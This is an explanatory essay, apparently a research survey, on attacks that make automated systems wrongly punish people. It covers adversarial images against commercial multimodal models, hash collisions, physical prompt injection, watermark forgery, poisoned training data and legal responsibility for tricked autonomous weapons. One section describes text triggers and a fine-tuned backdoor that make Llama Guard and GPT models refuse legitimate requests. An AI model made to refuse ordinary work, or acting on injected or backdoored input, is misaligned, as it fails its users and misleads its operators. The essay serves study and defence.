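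People usually discuss this kind of impersonation as a way to unlock someone's phone or get through a door. It would also work for identity forgery. If a thief wore the glasses in a shop with face recognition, the system would record the theft under the victim's name. Making the victim match a face on a watch list is harder, because the victim would have to wear the glasses.

Attackers rarely know which model a shop or an airport uses. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) still lists making wearable attacks transfer to unknown commercial systems as a central challenge. In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) tested a method that requires no knowledge of the model and no optimisation. They used Pepper's ghost, a Victorian stage illusion, placing a pane of glass at 45 degrees between a camera and a face so that it reflected another face from a tablet. Although the glass reflected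 only about 9% of the light, five open-source face matchers accepted the reflected identity, at varying rates. The method also evaded software designed to detect masks and blended faces.

These tests used a photograph on a laptop in place of a live attacker, which Fitzsimmons and Czajka defend as easier to reproduce. They conclude that live subjects would not change the result, but they did not test live subjects or cameras that measure depth by projecting a light pattern. An attacker would also have to set up a tablet and a sheet of glass in front of a security camera without anyone objecting.

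### Vision models in 2026

The glasses and the turtle fooled models that are now about a decade old. The models now used to describe or assess pictures are far more capable, and their owners keep the weights secret. Attackers therefore optimise an image on several open models and hope that it also fools the closed ones. It often does, because models trained on similar data learn similar features.

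Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, take a source picture x and a target picture z. If F₁, F₂ and so on are the features that the open models extract, they look for the change d that minimises

D(F₁(x + d), F₁(z)) + D(F₂(x + d), F₂(z)) + …

where D measures how far apart two sets of features are. They used five open models and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16 steps out of 255. They then asked commercial models to describe the altered pictures. An attack succeeded if another model judged the description sufficiently similar to the commercial model's own description of the target.

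The attack succeeded in 75.0% of cases on average across 1,000 pairs of pictures and six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In August 2026 Jia and colleagues repeated it on five newer models. The average success rate was 66.7%, ranging from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was more vulnerable than the Gemini 3.5 Flash in the first group. Cleaning up the pictures first helped only somewhat. In a test on 100 pairs, JPEG compression reduced the success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and DISCO, a learned method that was the best of six defences, reduced it to 58.7%.

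Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) report even higher figures in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*: 97% on GPT-5, 85% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They first covered parts of the picture to see how the commercial model's description changed, which took 121 queries per image. They then concentrated their changes where the description seemed easiest to alter. A version that never queried the commercial model still reached 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 60% with extended reasoning switched on.

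The two sets of figures aren't comparable, because Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy accepted a looser resemblance as success. On their stricter measure, GPT-5's description contained or implied all three keywords assigned to the target in only 22% of cases, though it matched at least one in 91%. Results also depend heavily on the set-up. An older method called M-Attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 42.5% of cases for Jia and colleagues but in only 9% for Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, even though the second test was looser. Both papers show that an attacker can often plant the gist of a chosen picture in a current commercial model's description, which might be enough to trigger an enforcement system that reacts to the word "gun".

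Neither team tested an enforcement system, however. The prompt was a request to describe the image, and the target pictures came from a collection of everyday photographs. A moderation system might use a more specific prompt, combine several models or take into account who posted the picture. The attacker also needs a picture of the violation to use as a target. A picture of a rifle is easy to get, but obtaining child abuse material is itself a serious crime.

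If the method does carry over, an attacker may not have to start again for each photograph that the victim posts. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes a single pattern for each target that works on many different source pictures.

In a physical setting, plain writing may work better than hidden patterns. Text placed in the scene misled vision-language models in more than 80% of the real-world tests in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), in different lighting and from different angles. The text has to be larger when the camera is further away, and anyone passing can read it. Projected light is subtler, but in the experiments in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) it mainly degraded the models' performance.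 That could help somebody hide from a system, though an attacker who wants to frame someone has to control which wrong answer the model gives.

People who attack deployed machine-learning systems also rely mostly on simple tricks, according to *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, a 2022 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, who include researchers from industry. Its main examples are evasions such as disguised phishing pages. There is no well-documented case of anyone using an optimised adversarial image to get another person punished, and an attacker who wants a rival's account closed can usually find an easier method.

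### Matching pictures by their fingerprints

Some enforcement systems never judge what a picture shows. They compare it with a list of known illegal pictures, mostly images of child sexual abuse, using a short fingerprint called a perceptual hash. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. A perceptual hash h(x) barely changes when someone resizes or recompresses the picture, so the system can report a match whenever

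distance between h(x) and h(listed picture) ≤ t

The tolerance t lets the system catch altered copies, but it also means an attacker doesn't have to match a listed hash exactly. The attacker starts with a harmless picture and searches for a small change that brings its hash within t of a listed one.

This became a public controversy in August 2021, when Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs being uploaded to iCloud. A neural network computed the hash, called NeuralHash, and the phones' software already contained an early version. Within two weeks a developer had extracted it and published instructions for running it. Hours later a researcher posted a grey, noisy image with the same hash as a photograph of a dog. Anish Athalye, who worked on the turtle experiment, then released a program that altered ordinary pictures until they matched a chosen hash.

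Accidental collisions were much rarer. Brad Dwyer of the software company Roboflow searched more than a million photographs in ImageNet, a standard research collection, and found two pairs of different pictures with identical hashes. Apple had quoted similarly low error rates, but these, like an operator's precision figures, did not cover deliberate collisions.

Apple replied that the extracted code was not the final version and that it had planned for deliberate collisions. An account would need about 30 matches before Apple could examine any of them. A second, secret hash on Apple's servers would then check the matches, and after that a person would look at small copies of the pictures. An attacker can't easily optimise against the second hash, because nobody outside Apple has it. The human check might be fooled, because some images look completely different after software shrinks them.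 Quiring (2021), in *On the Security of Machine Learning Beyond the Feature Space*, analyses such images and develops scaling methods that prevent the trick. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022, after objections mostly about surveillance.

The older systems remain in wide use. Microsoft helped to develop PhotoDNA in 2009, and Facebook published PDQ in 2019. Neither uses a neural network, but Prokos and colleagues showed in *Squint Hard Enough* (2023) that optimisation works on them too. They altered harmless pictures so that their hashes matched chosen targets under both systems. They worried, among other things, that somebody could alter a political image to match the hash of illegal material and so stop people from sharing it.

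To frame someone this way, an attacker would need the hash of a picture that is on the list. The lists are confidential, and possessing a listed picture to compute its hash is a crime. The attacker would then have to get the altered picture into the victim's account. Anyone who opened it would see something harmless, which should clear the victim, but a company may act before anyone opens it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court considered a report that Google had sent to the authorities after hash matches on four attachments that no employee had opened, though those matches were apparently correct. No public case shows an attacker using a collision to get an innocent person reported.

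### Filters that refuse the wrong requests

Companies that offer language models often run each request through a second model, which filters out dangerous content. Attackers usually try to get harmful requests past this filter. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) instead looked for short pieces of text that make it reject harmless requests. They started with an openly harmful request that the filter would certainly block. A program then replaced and deleted fragments of the request, keeping versions that were shorter and less recognisable but still caused a rejection.

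Adding about 30 characters of apparent nonsense to legitimate requests made Llama Guard 3, a filter Meta had released the year before, block more than 97% of them. The same text worked across general questions, programming, mathematics and reading tasks, and was most effective when the user's own request was short. Banning a list of toxic words from the inserted text made it longer but hardly less effective. Later versions of Llama Guard were also more vulnerable to the attack. With the text at a random position in the request, the first version blocked 53.5% of legitimate requests and the third blocked 83.5%.

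To get these results, the attacker needed access to the filter's weights, which Meta publishes, and to the victim's requests, for instance through a security hole in the victim's software or a malicious prompt template that the victim has downloaded. Someone with that much access could cause trouble in simpler ways, such as crashing the program. Zhang and colleagues answer that a refusal is harder to trace, since the user sees only an apparently overcautious AI service.

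Even without access to the model's weights, the attack blocked about 85% of requests on Llama Guard 3 when the text came at the beginning or end. On GPT-4o it blocked at most 15.5%, and text optimised on Llama Guard 3 blocked only 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning protects GPT-4o, but this is doubtful because GPT-4o does not reason step by step before it answers. The attack may instead have been less effective because GPT-4o differs from the filter on which they developed the text. Meta released Llama Guard 3 in July 2024, and these percentages can't be applied to the filters of late 2026 without new tests.

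An attacker who can corrupt the training data can also plant a trigger there. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 20 examples, some of which paired an innocuous sentence with a refusal. The model then refused 77.8% of legitimate requests that contained the sentence. GPT-4o again refused fewer, at 12.5%.

Meta warns in its documentation for Llama Guard 3 that adversarial attacks may bypass the filter or alter its intended use, but it offers no specific protection against false alarms. The defences that Zhang and colleagues tried had drawbacks. Two reduced the filter's detection of unsafe requests to below 30% while raising the false alarm rate above 10%. The researchers also advise operators and users who notice a burst of refusals to inspect what the software is sending, which would expose the inserted text at once.

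### False accusations of copying

AI developers also want automated evidence against one another. A company that suspects a rival of copying its model can't usually inspect the rival's weights, but it can ask the rival's model questions. Under many proposed schemes, the owner secretly teaches a model odd answers to a few test inputs, which is called watermarking, or finds inputs on which it already behaves distinctively, which is called fingerprinting. If the suspect model gives the same odd answers, it was probably copied. A judge calculates

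A = (number of test inputs with the registered answer) / (number of test inputs)

and upholds the accusation if A exceeds a threshold T. To stop people from inventing evidence afterwards, the judge can require the owner to register the test inputs, with a timestamp, before the suspect's model appears.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, found a way to cheat despite the timestamp. A dishonest accuser registers adversarial examples that are likely to produce the same mistake in any model trained for the same task. If a competitor's independently trained model later makes those mistakes, the judge takes them as proof of theft. The accuser doesn't need to see the competitor's model, because the trigger is a weakness that the models share.

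Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes and attacked five well-known ones. False claims succeeded against all five in realistic configurations, including a claim to the model behind Amazon's Rekognition image service. The judge could raise the threshold T, but then a real thief could escape by slightly modifying the stolen model. Liu and colleagues argue that stopping false claims in schemes of this type is as hard as preventing adversarial examples that transfer between models. The judge could also test the accuser's inputs on other models known to be independent. If those models fail too, the evidence is worthless. However, the judge would have to obtain suitable models for each dispute, which could be very expensive for a large modern system.

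Watermarks in text raise a related problem. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set out the best-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model writes each word (strictly, each token), a secret rule divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the model favours the green ones. A detector that knows the rule counts the green words. If a text has n words, g of them green, and chance alone would make a fraction γ green, the detector computes

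z = (g − γn) / √(γ(1 − γ)n)

Suppose that half the vocabulary is green and a 200-word text contains 140 green words. Chance would give about 100, so the z-score is about 5.7. A person writing without the rule would produce such a text less than once in 100 million attempts, but that figure does not apply to someone who deliberately uses green words.

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev showed in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) that an outsider can learn to forge a model's watermark. They collected answers from a watermarked model and noted which words followed one another more often than in ordinary text. This let them estimate the watermarking rule and write new text that passed as watermarked in more than 80% of attempts, for under $50. A forger could use this method to make abusive text appear to come from a particular company's model. A forger able to edit a student's essay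 could also make it look machine-written.

*No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang et al., 2024) describes an even simpler forgery. Designers want a watermark to survive light editing so that a cheat can't easily remove it. An attacker can therefore change a few words of a harmless watermarked answer to make it false or offensive, and leave the watermark intact. In this case the model did write most of the text.

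Google's Gemini models use a watermark called SynthID-Text. Its developers acknowledged in *Nature* in 2024 that watermarks of this kind are vulnerable to forgery as well as removal. *Publicly Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze and colleagues, 2023) proposes a watermark based on a digital signature. Only the holder of the secret key could create one, which makes it close to an attributable fault. But to prevent small edits that change the meaning, the signature has to cover the exact wording, and then those same edits destroy the watermark.

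Style is even weaker evidence of authorship. Some programs try to identify the author of a piece of software from habits such as layout, word choice and structure. Quiring wrote a tool that rewrites code without changing what it does, and it misled such programs in most cases. The tool can also imitate a chosen developer's style, so someone could use it on malware to lead an investigator to an innocent programmer, though this too has only been tested in the laboratory.

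### Teaching a filter the wrong lesson

All these attacks except the fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o leave the model as its operator built it. Poisoning attacks the model while it is still learning. The classic examples date from the mid-2000s, when computer worms could spread faster than people could write filters to stop them. Researchers built programs that collected suspicious traffic, compared it with normal traffic and wrote the filtering rules, or signatures, automatically. The suspicious half of this training data came from the worm's author.

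Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Paragraph* (2006), attacked one such program, Polygraph. Some of their attacks help a worm evade detection. The worm can carry hundreds of irrelevant "red herring" features until the program builds them into its signature, and then drop them one at a time, so that each new signature is soon out of date. In their model of an outbreak among a million vulnerable computers, the worm infected 330,000 before an accurate signature appeared, compared with about 5,000 without this attack.

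Another attack, the "correlated outlier", can turn the filter on innocent traffic. One version of Polygraph gave each message a score by multiplying together, for every suspicious feature it contained,

(share of worm samples with the feature) / (share of innocent samples with the feature)

The attacker picks a group of features that normally occur together in one kind of innocent request. Each copy of the worm carries a random selection of them. The program correctly learns that these features are more common in worms than in normal traffic. But the innocent requests contain all of the features, while each copy of the worm contains only some of them, so the innocent requests can end up with the higher score.

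Suppose there are ten such features, each copy of the worm carries three, and each feature appears in 5% of innocent requests. Each feature then multiplies a message's score by 0.30 / 0.05 = 6. The innocent request carries all ten, seven more than the worm, so its score gains an extra factor of 6⁷, or about 280,000. The worm's essential features raise its score too, but the innocent request still scores higher unless those features are rarer than about one in 280,000 in normal traffic.

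Any threshold low enough to catch the worm now also blocks the innocent requests. Polygraph set its threshold to allow a small, fixed rate of false alarms, so an attacker could get a sufficiently rare kind of request blocked without exceeding that rate. Newsome and colleagues call this a "very targeted denial-of-service attack". Checking the labels would not help, because every worm sample in the training data really is a worm.

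Newsome and colleagues note that the same method would work on spam filters, for instance with phrases from job offers. They doubt that a spammer would profit from tailoring such an attack to one person, though someone with a grudge might find it worth the effort.

At about the same time, Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, described attacks that cause a defence to generate signatures matching normal traffic, much as an allergic immune system reacts to something harmless. The natural remedy is to test each new signature on a recording of normal traffic before using it. Chung and Mok later devised two attacks that this check could not stop. A recording cannot include all legitimate traffic, especially traffic that has not yet occurred.

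Newsome and colleagues preferred to run the vulnerable program under observation and find out which parts of a message let the worm in. The signature would ignore red herrings because they have no effect on the break-in. This requires the operator to run the vulnerable software at each monitoring point. It works because a worm has to do something measurable, whereas a spam filter can't run an email to find out whether it is spam.

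Automatic worm signatures of this type never came into wide use, so those attacks remained in the laboratory. The best-documented case of similar poisoning outside the laboratory comes from the antivirus industry. In 2010 the security company Kaspersky suspected that competitors were copying its verdicts. It created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal, a service through which antivirus companies share samples, that it considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies were flagging them too.

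In 2015 Joseph Menn of Reuters reported that two former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of secretly inserting malicious code into copies of important, harmless files and submitting them anonymously, so that rival products would learn to delete the clean originals from customers' computers. Kaspersky denied the accusation. Microsoft, AVG and Avast confirmed to Reuters that someone had tried to induce such false alarms, but did not say who. Dennis Batchelder, who ran Microsoft's antimalware research, said that in 2013 the company's antivirus program had quarantined a piece of printer software. His team found that somebody had added malicious code to a copy of the legitimate file, and that Microsoft's system had learned to treat the two as the same. The attacker did not need access to the model and, as far as anyone knows, did not compute any gradients.

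## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon is tricked into attacking a bystander?

Lawyers have begun to ask what would follow if someone used such tricks on a weapon. In the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Jonathan Kwik, who studies international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, builds a scenario around the printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle. An army, Alpha, occupies a town and guards it with AI-controlled sentry guns that have never mistaken a villager for a soldier. One Friday the guns shoot dozens of people walking home from the market, all carrying turtle figurines that a vendor gave away that morning. The outcry forces Alpha to withdraw all its guns. Weeks later, its investigators conclude that the enemy, Beta, had printed the turtles with a pattern that the guns classified as a rifle and smuggled them into the town.

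The story is fictional, and there is no documented case like it. Kwik thought it could have happened with the technology of 2024, but the turtle experiment doesn't show that. Unlike the researchers, Beta would first have to obtain the guns' model or a similar enough one, and the pattern would have to work at the distance from which the guns fire. Still, the legal question would be much the same if Beta had used some other trick.

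The word "attacker" is confusing here because the law places duties on whoever carries out an "attack", and the dispute is about who that is. Below, "the deceiver" therefore means Beta, whatever its legal status, and "the operator" means Alpha.

### Why a belligerent would redirect fire

Kwik lists six aims that a deceiver, Beta, might have when facing an autonomous weapon used by Alpha. Beta could hide its soldiers from the weapon, have them classified as protected people such as Red Cross staff, or make a target area appear full of civilians so that Alpha calls off a strike. It could also try to make Alpha stop trusting the system. These four aims don't require the weapon to hit anyone else, but the other two involve steering it into attacking Alpha's own forces or civilians.

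Friendly fire would appeal to a deceiver because Alpha's tank would destroy Alpha's other tanks at Alpha's expense, but it is difficult to arrange. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, the full article behind the scenario, suggests that it would probably take a backdoor, a response planted during training that stays inactive until the deceiver shows the system a chosen signal. Otherwise Alpha would soon notice that its vehicles kept shooting at one another.

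A force that tricks an occupier's guns into killing villagers gains politically. The occupier loses support in the town and abroad, and may have to withdraw a fleet of guns that otherwise work. A weak force could do this with a printer and a skilled technical team. The deceiver risks taking the blame if the truth comes out, but in the story that happens weeks later, after the guns are gone.

### Control and influence

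The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, reserves its strictest duties for attacks. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", whether in offence or defence. Whoever carries out an attack must direct it only at military targets (the principle of distinction). The expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain (the principle of proportionality). The attacking side must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians.

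A party that isn't attacking must take constant care to spare civilians and may not set off an obvious massacre, but unlike an attacker, it doesn't have to weigh likely civilian deaths against its military gain.

Most deception in war is lawful. If a bomber crew falls for a decoy and hits a farmhouse, the bombing is still an attack by the crew's side. Hacking is treated differently in the Oslo Manual, a non-binding 2020 text that records what a group of legal experts could broadly agree on. Under its Rule 45, a person who seizes control of a weapon becomes responsible for its use, according to how much control they have and for how long.

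The turtles fit neither case well. Beta hasn't taken control of the guns, since it can't aim them, fire them or switch them off, but it has decided whom they will shoot. Alpha can argue that nobody could have seen the pattern, and Beta can argue that Alpha's guns fired the shots. Kwik is less worried about this argument than about the time before the attack, when each side can assume that the other has the duty to protect the villagers.

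In cases of partial interference, the Oslo experts thought responsibility should pass to someone who makes a weapon strike a target they choose, or who intends it to hit civilians or fire indiscriminately. If the person interfering only foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate, the duties of an attacker seem to stay with the operator. If the two sides are still fighting over control, the experts accepted that it may be impossible to hold either responsible.

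### Five strategies

Kwik sorts deceptions by what the deceiver wants and knows. Many lawyers already accept that a cyber operation is an attack if it foreseeably causes death, injury or damage. Kwik applies the same reasoning to printed patterns, which harm nobody by themselves, and to poisoned data.

| Strategy | Harm to the operator's forces | Harm to civilians | Is the deception an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
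| Military false positive | Intended | Known, risked or not expected | Yes |
| Civilian false positive | Known, risked or not expected | Intended | Yes |
| Agnostic false positive | Known, risked or not expected | Known, risked or not expected | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| False negative | Not expected | Not expected | Usually not |
| Random drop | Risked or not expected | Risked or not expected | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |

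In a military false positive, the deceiver makes the weapon fire on its own side. This can be lawful, but the deceiver takes on all the duties of an attacker, such as waiting until few civilians are near. A civilian false positive is always unlawful, because civilians are the intended target.

An agnostic false positive makes the weapon waste its shots, and the deceiver doesn't care whether they hit trees, barrels or a bus. This isn't steering, because the deceiver hasn't chosen a victim, but it can still be an attack. A false negative hides the deceiver's own forces. Some lawyers might call this an attack if it severely damages the enemy's military capacity. In a random drop, the deceiver makes the weapon less accurate, hoping the operator will stop using it.

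Responsibility depends heavily on what counts as foreseeable. Suppose a deceiver poisons a weapon's training data so that it fires too readily, and the operator plans to deploy it next month. Kwik thinks the harm is too remote to make the poisoning an attack, because the harm depends on where and how the operator uses the weapon. A backdoor is much more likely to count as an attack, since the deceiver can choose when and where to trigger it.

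Kwik also goes further than the Oslo experts. He would treat a deceiver as the attacker if the deceiver can foresee that a pattern will make the weapon indiscriminate, even without any wish to harm civilians. He reasons that the operator often can't detect the pattern in time, so the deceiver may be the only party able to protect anyone.

This rule has an awkward consequence for one of Kwik's own examples of an agnostic false positive, the false British intelligence reports that led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods. He may mean the reports about V-1s, which R. V. Jones foresaw would bring more bombs down on the suburbs. If so, the rule implies that Britain was attacking south-east London and had a duty to weigh the deaths there against those it prevented in the centre. A definition of attack as violence "against the adversary" probably does not cover this.

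### The turtles under the framework

Beta wanted the villagers to die, so its plan was a civilian false positive. Handing out the turtles was therefore itself an attack, which Beta carried out through Alpha's guns. It broke Article 51(2) of the protocol, which forbids attacks on civilians, and may have been a war crime. The attack would break that article even if the town were Beta's own, because the protocol's rules on attacks also cover a country's own territory while the enemy controls it.

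The case is easy because the story includes Beta's motive. Suppose instead that Beta only wanted the guns to use up their ammunition while its troops slipped past, and gave the turtles to villagers because villagers would carry them around. Beta doesn't want to kill anyone, but it can easily foresee that the guns will fire at whoever carries a turtle. Under Kwik's test, this is still an attack. If Beta had hung the turtles on fence posts in an empty field, and a child had later taken one home, the child's death would have been much harder to foresee, and Beta would probably have used a lawful ruse.

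In a real investigation, the deceiver's motive would be in dispute. Kwik suggests inferring it from the technique, so that a backdoor with precise effects would point to a deceiver who wanted those effects. But a deceiver can remove a pattern once it has worked, and the records of what the weapon detected belong to the operator, who has an interest in blaming someone else. Kwik concedes that his framework mainly helps parties who are trying to obey the law, and Beta, in his scenario, is not trying to.

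### Boothby's questions

William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, is more reluctant to shift responsibility. In earlier work he used the term "parry" for turning a weapon away from its target without choosing a new one, and argued that a parry doesn't make the defender the attacker. In the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), he again doubts that deflection alone is a violent act, but sees a strong case for holding the defender responsible when the defender takes complete control of the weapon and uses it to cause harm. He expects many cases to fall between these two, where it will be hard to tell who attacked whom.

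The Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states could be such a case. If Russian forces only pushed the drones away from a port, then by Boothby's reasoning they would still be Ukrainian weapons in a Ukrainian attack. If Russian forces chose a place in Latvia and falsified the drones' position to send them there, they picked the target and would be responsible under the Oslo experts' approach. Under Kwik's test, if it also covers spoofing, the answer might fall between these two. After several drones had strayed, anyone who kept spoofing near the border could foresee that more would cross it, but not where they would land.

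When a deflected missile falls on a third country, the United Nations Charter's ban on using force against other states may also apply. Boothby asks whether the state that deflected the missile, the state that fired it or both would have broken that ban, and whether it matters what each knew in advance. He leaves these questions open.

Boothby also asks what happens if no person chose the deception. For example, an AI system in one state's missile might select a target, and another state's AI-controlled defence might interfere with it, so that the missile hits civilians. He wonders whether criminal law can sensibly deal with this. Kwik's framework is also hard to apply, because it depends on a state of mind, and software has none that a court would recognise. The natural alternative is to ask what the people who switched on the defence expected it to do. That works if its makers knew that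 it tended to send missiles into towns, but not if neither side could have predicted how the two systems would interact, a difficulty that Kwik himself raises about interference with drone swarms.

### Can a machine be betrayed?

Additional Protocol I also forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading the enemy to believe that the law protects you, intending to betray that trust. The standard example is waving a white flag and then opening fire. The ban doesn't cover the turtles, because they do the reverse and make protected people look like fighters.

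The ban on perfidy might cover another of Kwik's examples, in which Beta's soldiers wear sunglasses that make an autonomous tank classify them as Red Cross staff, then walk up to it unharmed and destroy it. Someone could argue that the tank carries out its commander's will, so deceiving the tank deceives the commander. Kwik prefers to read the ban as applying only when a person is deceived. In his view, a machine only executes its program and has no trust to betray, although the answer may change if a soldier calls off a strike because of what the machine reports.

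That reading follows the treaty's wording, but it weakens the rule at a time when armies are taking people out of these decisions. The ban exists partly so that soldiers can safely respect a red cross when they see one. If Beta's troops repeatedly get past Alpha's tanks as false Red Cross staff, Alpha has a reason to make the tanks ignore that label, and real medical workers will suffer for it. Proof is also difficult, because Beta can't see the output of the tank's software and may know only that the sunglasses work.

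### What the operator owed

Even if Beta was the attacker, Alpha can still be responsible, because under the protocol one side's violations don't release the other from its own duties towards civilians. States must review new weapons before using them, and Boothby has argued that they must do everything feasible to protect those weapons against known kinds of interference. Kwik agrees that the operator must keep testing and monitoring, but only for deceptions that the operator could foresee and identify. By that standard, an operator who approves a model built on carelessly collected data is easier to blame than one who misses a well-hidden backdoor.

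Alpha could hardly claim ignorance of the danger, since the turtle experiment dates from 2017. It might fairly say that it could not have spotted the pattern on these particular turtles, and that no test covers every possible pattern. But it could have taken precautions that don't depend on spotting the pattern, such as limiting the guns' hours and area, or making them stop and wait for a human operator after firing at one villager. The dozens of deaths suggest that nobody was watching, or that nobody could switch the guns off.

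Carrying a rifle doesn't make someone a lawful target, because farmers, guards and police officers carry them too. A gun that fires on anyone who seems to be armed was therefore likely to kill a civilian eventually, even without Beta's interference. Alpha would then answer for deploying the guns, and Beta for exploiting their firing rule to kill the villagers.

### Would a soldier have noticed?

In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) argue for human control because the small changes that fool a neural network don't fool people. A person would still have recognised the toy turtle, for example. Someone who takes a real part in the decision can therefore act as a fail-safe. Amoroso et al. regard the weakness as inherent in current deep learning, so they don't expect a technical fix to remove the need for this safeguard.

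How well this works depends on what the person sees. The chance that a false target gets through is

P(system wrong) × P(soldier wrong, given that the system is wrong)

If the soldier sees a clear camera picture, the second factor should be small, because the pattern has no effect on human eyes. If the screen shows only a dot marked "armed person", the soldier has almost no way to correct the mistake. Suppose that soldiers with the picture approve one false alarm in 20, and soldiers with only the dot approve 19 in 20. Of 40 villagers with turtles, two would be shot in the first case and 38 in the second, although a person approved every shot in both cases.

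The dots might still help an alert soldier, who could wonder why 40 gunmen were walking home from a market. But 40 gunmen are also a good reason to fire quickly, and the soldier would have learned to trust guns that had never made a mistake. Even the picture may not be enough, because a figurine in someone's hand several hundred metres away could look like a dark smudge, and the soldier might rely on the label to interpret it.

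Amoroso and colleagues warn that an enemy can also manipulate systems that only advise people, including the explanations meant to help people check the advice. In one experiment they describe, researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The classifier still recognised the truck, but its explanation pointed only to the cloudy sky behind it. If such a system mislabelled an object as a rifle, the explanation it gave a soldier might also be wrong.

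Responsibility is also harder to assign when a soldier decides whether to follow the system's advice. Kwik notes that the deception then harms people only through the soldier's decision. A court would have to ask whether the soldier reasonably followed the advice and whether the deceiver could foresee that the soldier would follow it.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. By December 2025, their expert group had a draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), that covered much of what went wrong in Kwik's town. It called for human judgement and control, realistic testing, limits on where and how long a weapon operates, and measures against people's tendency to trust machines too readily. It also stated that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. But it had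 no provision on enemies who deceive a weapon, so it did not cover how to divide responsibility between Alpha and Beta.

The group adopted a weaker version in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final text still affirms the need for human control and judgement, but omits references to reliability, predictability, explainability and traceability. The omission of traceability matters most for deception, because it may be impossible to tell a trick from a malfunction without records of what the weapon detected. The United States and Russia also forced the removal of a requirement that people review targets chosen by AI, according to a Washington Post report relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

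In November the treaty's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russia had objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). American policy is also unsettled. President Trump ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in June, but the government had not published it by late September, according to Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026).

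The turtle case would be simpler under a stricter proposal from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Alpha's sentry guns would then be illegal whether or not anyone had tricked them. Autonomous weapons that target tanks would remain legal, however, and a deceiver might still get one to mistake a bus for a tank.

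## How do people get their rivals punished on online platforms?

Getting a competitor's shop suspended may take only a web form, and platforms have caught people doing it. Social networks, video sites and online marketplaces all close accounts that break their rules, and a campaigner can lose an audience, or a business its income, overnight. Attackers in the documented cases mostly relied on one of four triggers: a large number of complaints, a legal notice, banned material in the victim's account, or praise that looked bought.

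### Complaints in bulk

A user who reports a post picks the rule it supposedly breaks. Software or a human reviewer then checks the post. If the complaint seems right, the platform removes the post and may add a strike to the account, and it closes accounts that collect enough strikes. Filing a report is free, and the accused person generally doesn't learn who filed it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses the term "mass reporting" for when people work together to abuse the reporting system and get accounts or posts wrongly taken down.

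In December 2021 Meta announced its first removal under a policy written to stop mass reporting. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) described a network in Vietnam that filed hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints against activists and other critics of the government. The members mostly used real accounts and duplicates of them, and some also forged evidence. According to a passage of the full report reproduced by Hack Liberty, many operators kept fake accounts posing as their targets so that they could report the genuine accounts as fake. A reviewer who checked such a complaint would have found two profiles of the same person.

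This was a different group from E47, a Vietnamese Facebook group that had mobilised its members to report posts they disliked. Facebook had removed E47 that July, according to Pearson's *Facebook says it removes accounts which targeted Vietnamese activists*. Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam’s government* records that Hanoi responded to the December removals by calling the people affected "anti-state".

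Early in the war in Ukraine, Meta (2022) removed a similar network in Russia that repeatedly reported people in both countries for invented violations. It had about 200 accounts, and its members coordinated mainly in a cooking-themed Facebook group of about 50 members, according to Euronews (2022). DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022) puts the number of complaints in the thousands. A few months later, Meta removed a network of about 2,800 accounts, groups and pages in Indonesia. Its members had accused people of hate speech, impersonation, terrorism and bullying, according to a statement quoted by Social Media Today.

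The earliest of these cases mixed false reports with hacking. In *Taking Action Against Hackers in Bangladesh and Vietnam*, Gleicher and Dvilyanski (2020) linked two Bangladeshi non-profit organisations to a campaign against local activists, journalists and religious minorities, including some living abroad. The campaigners reported their targets for made-up violations and also broke into accounts. At least once, they took over a page, removed its other administrators and disabled it themselves rather than getting the platform to do it.

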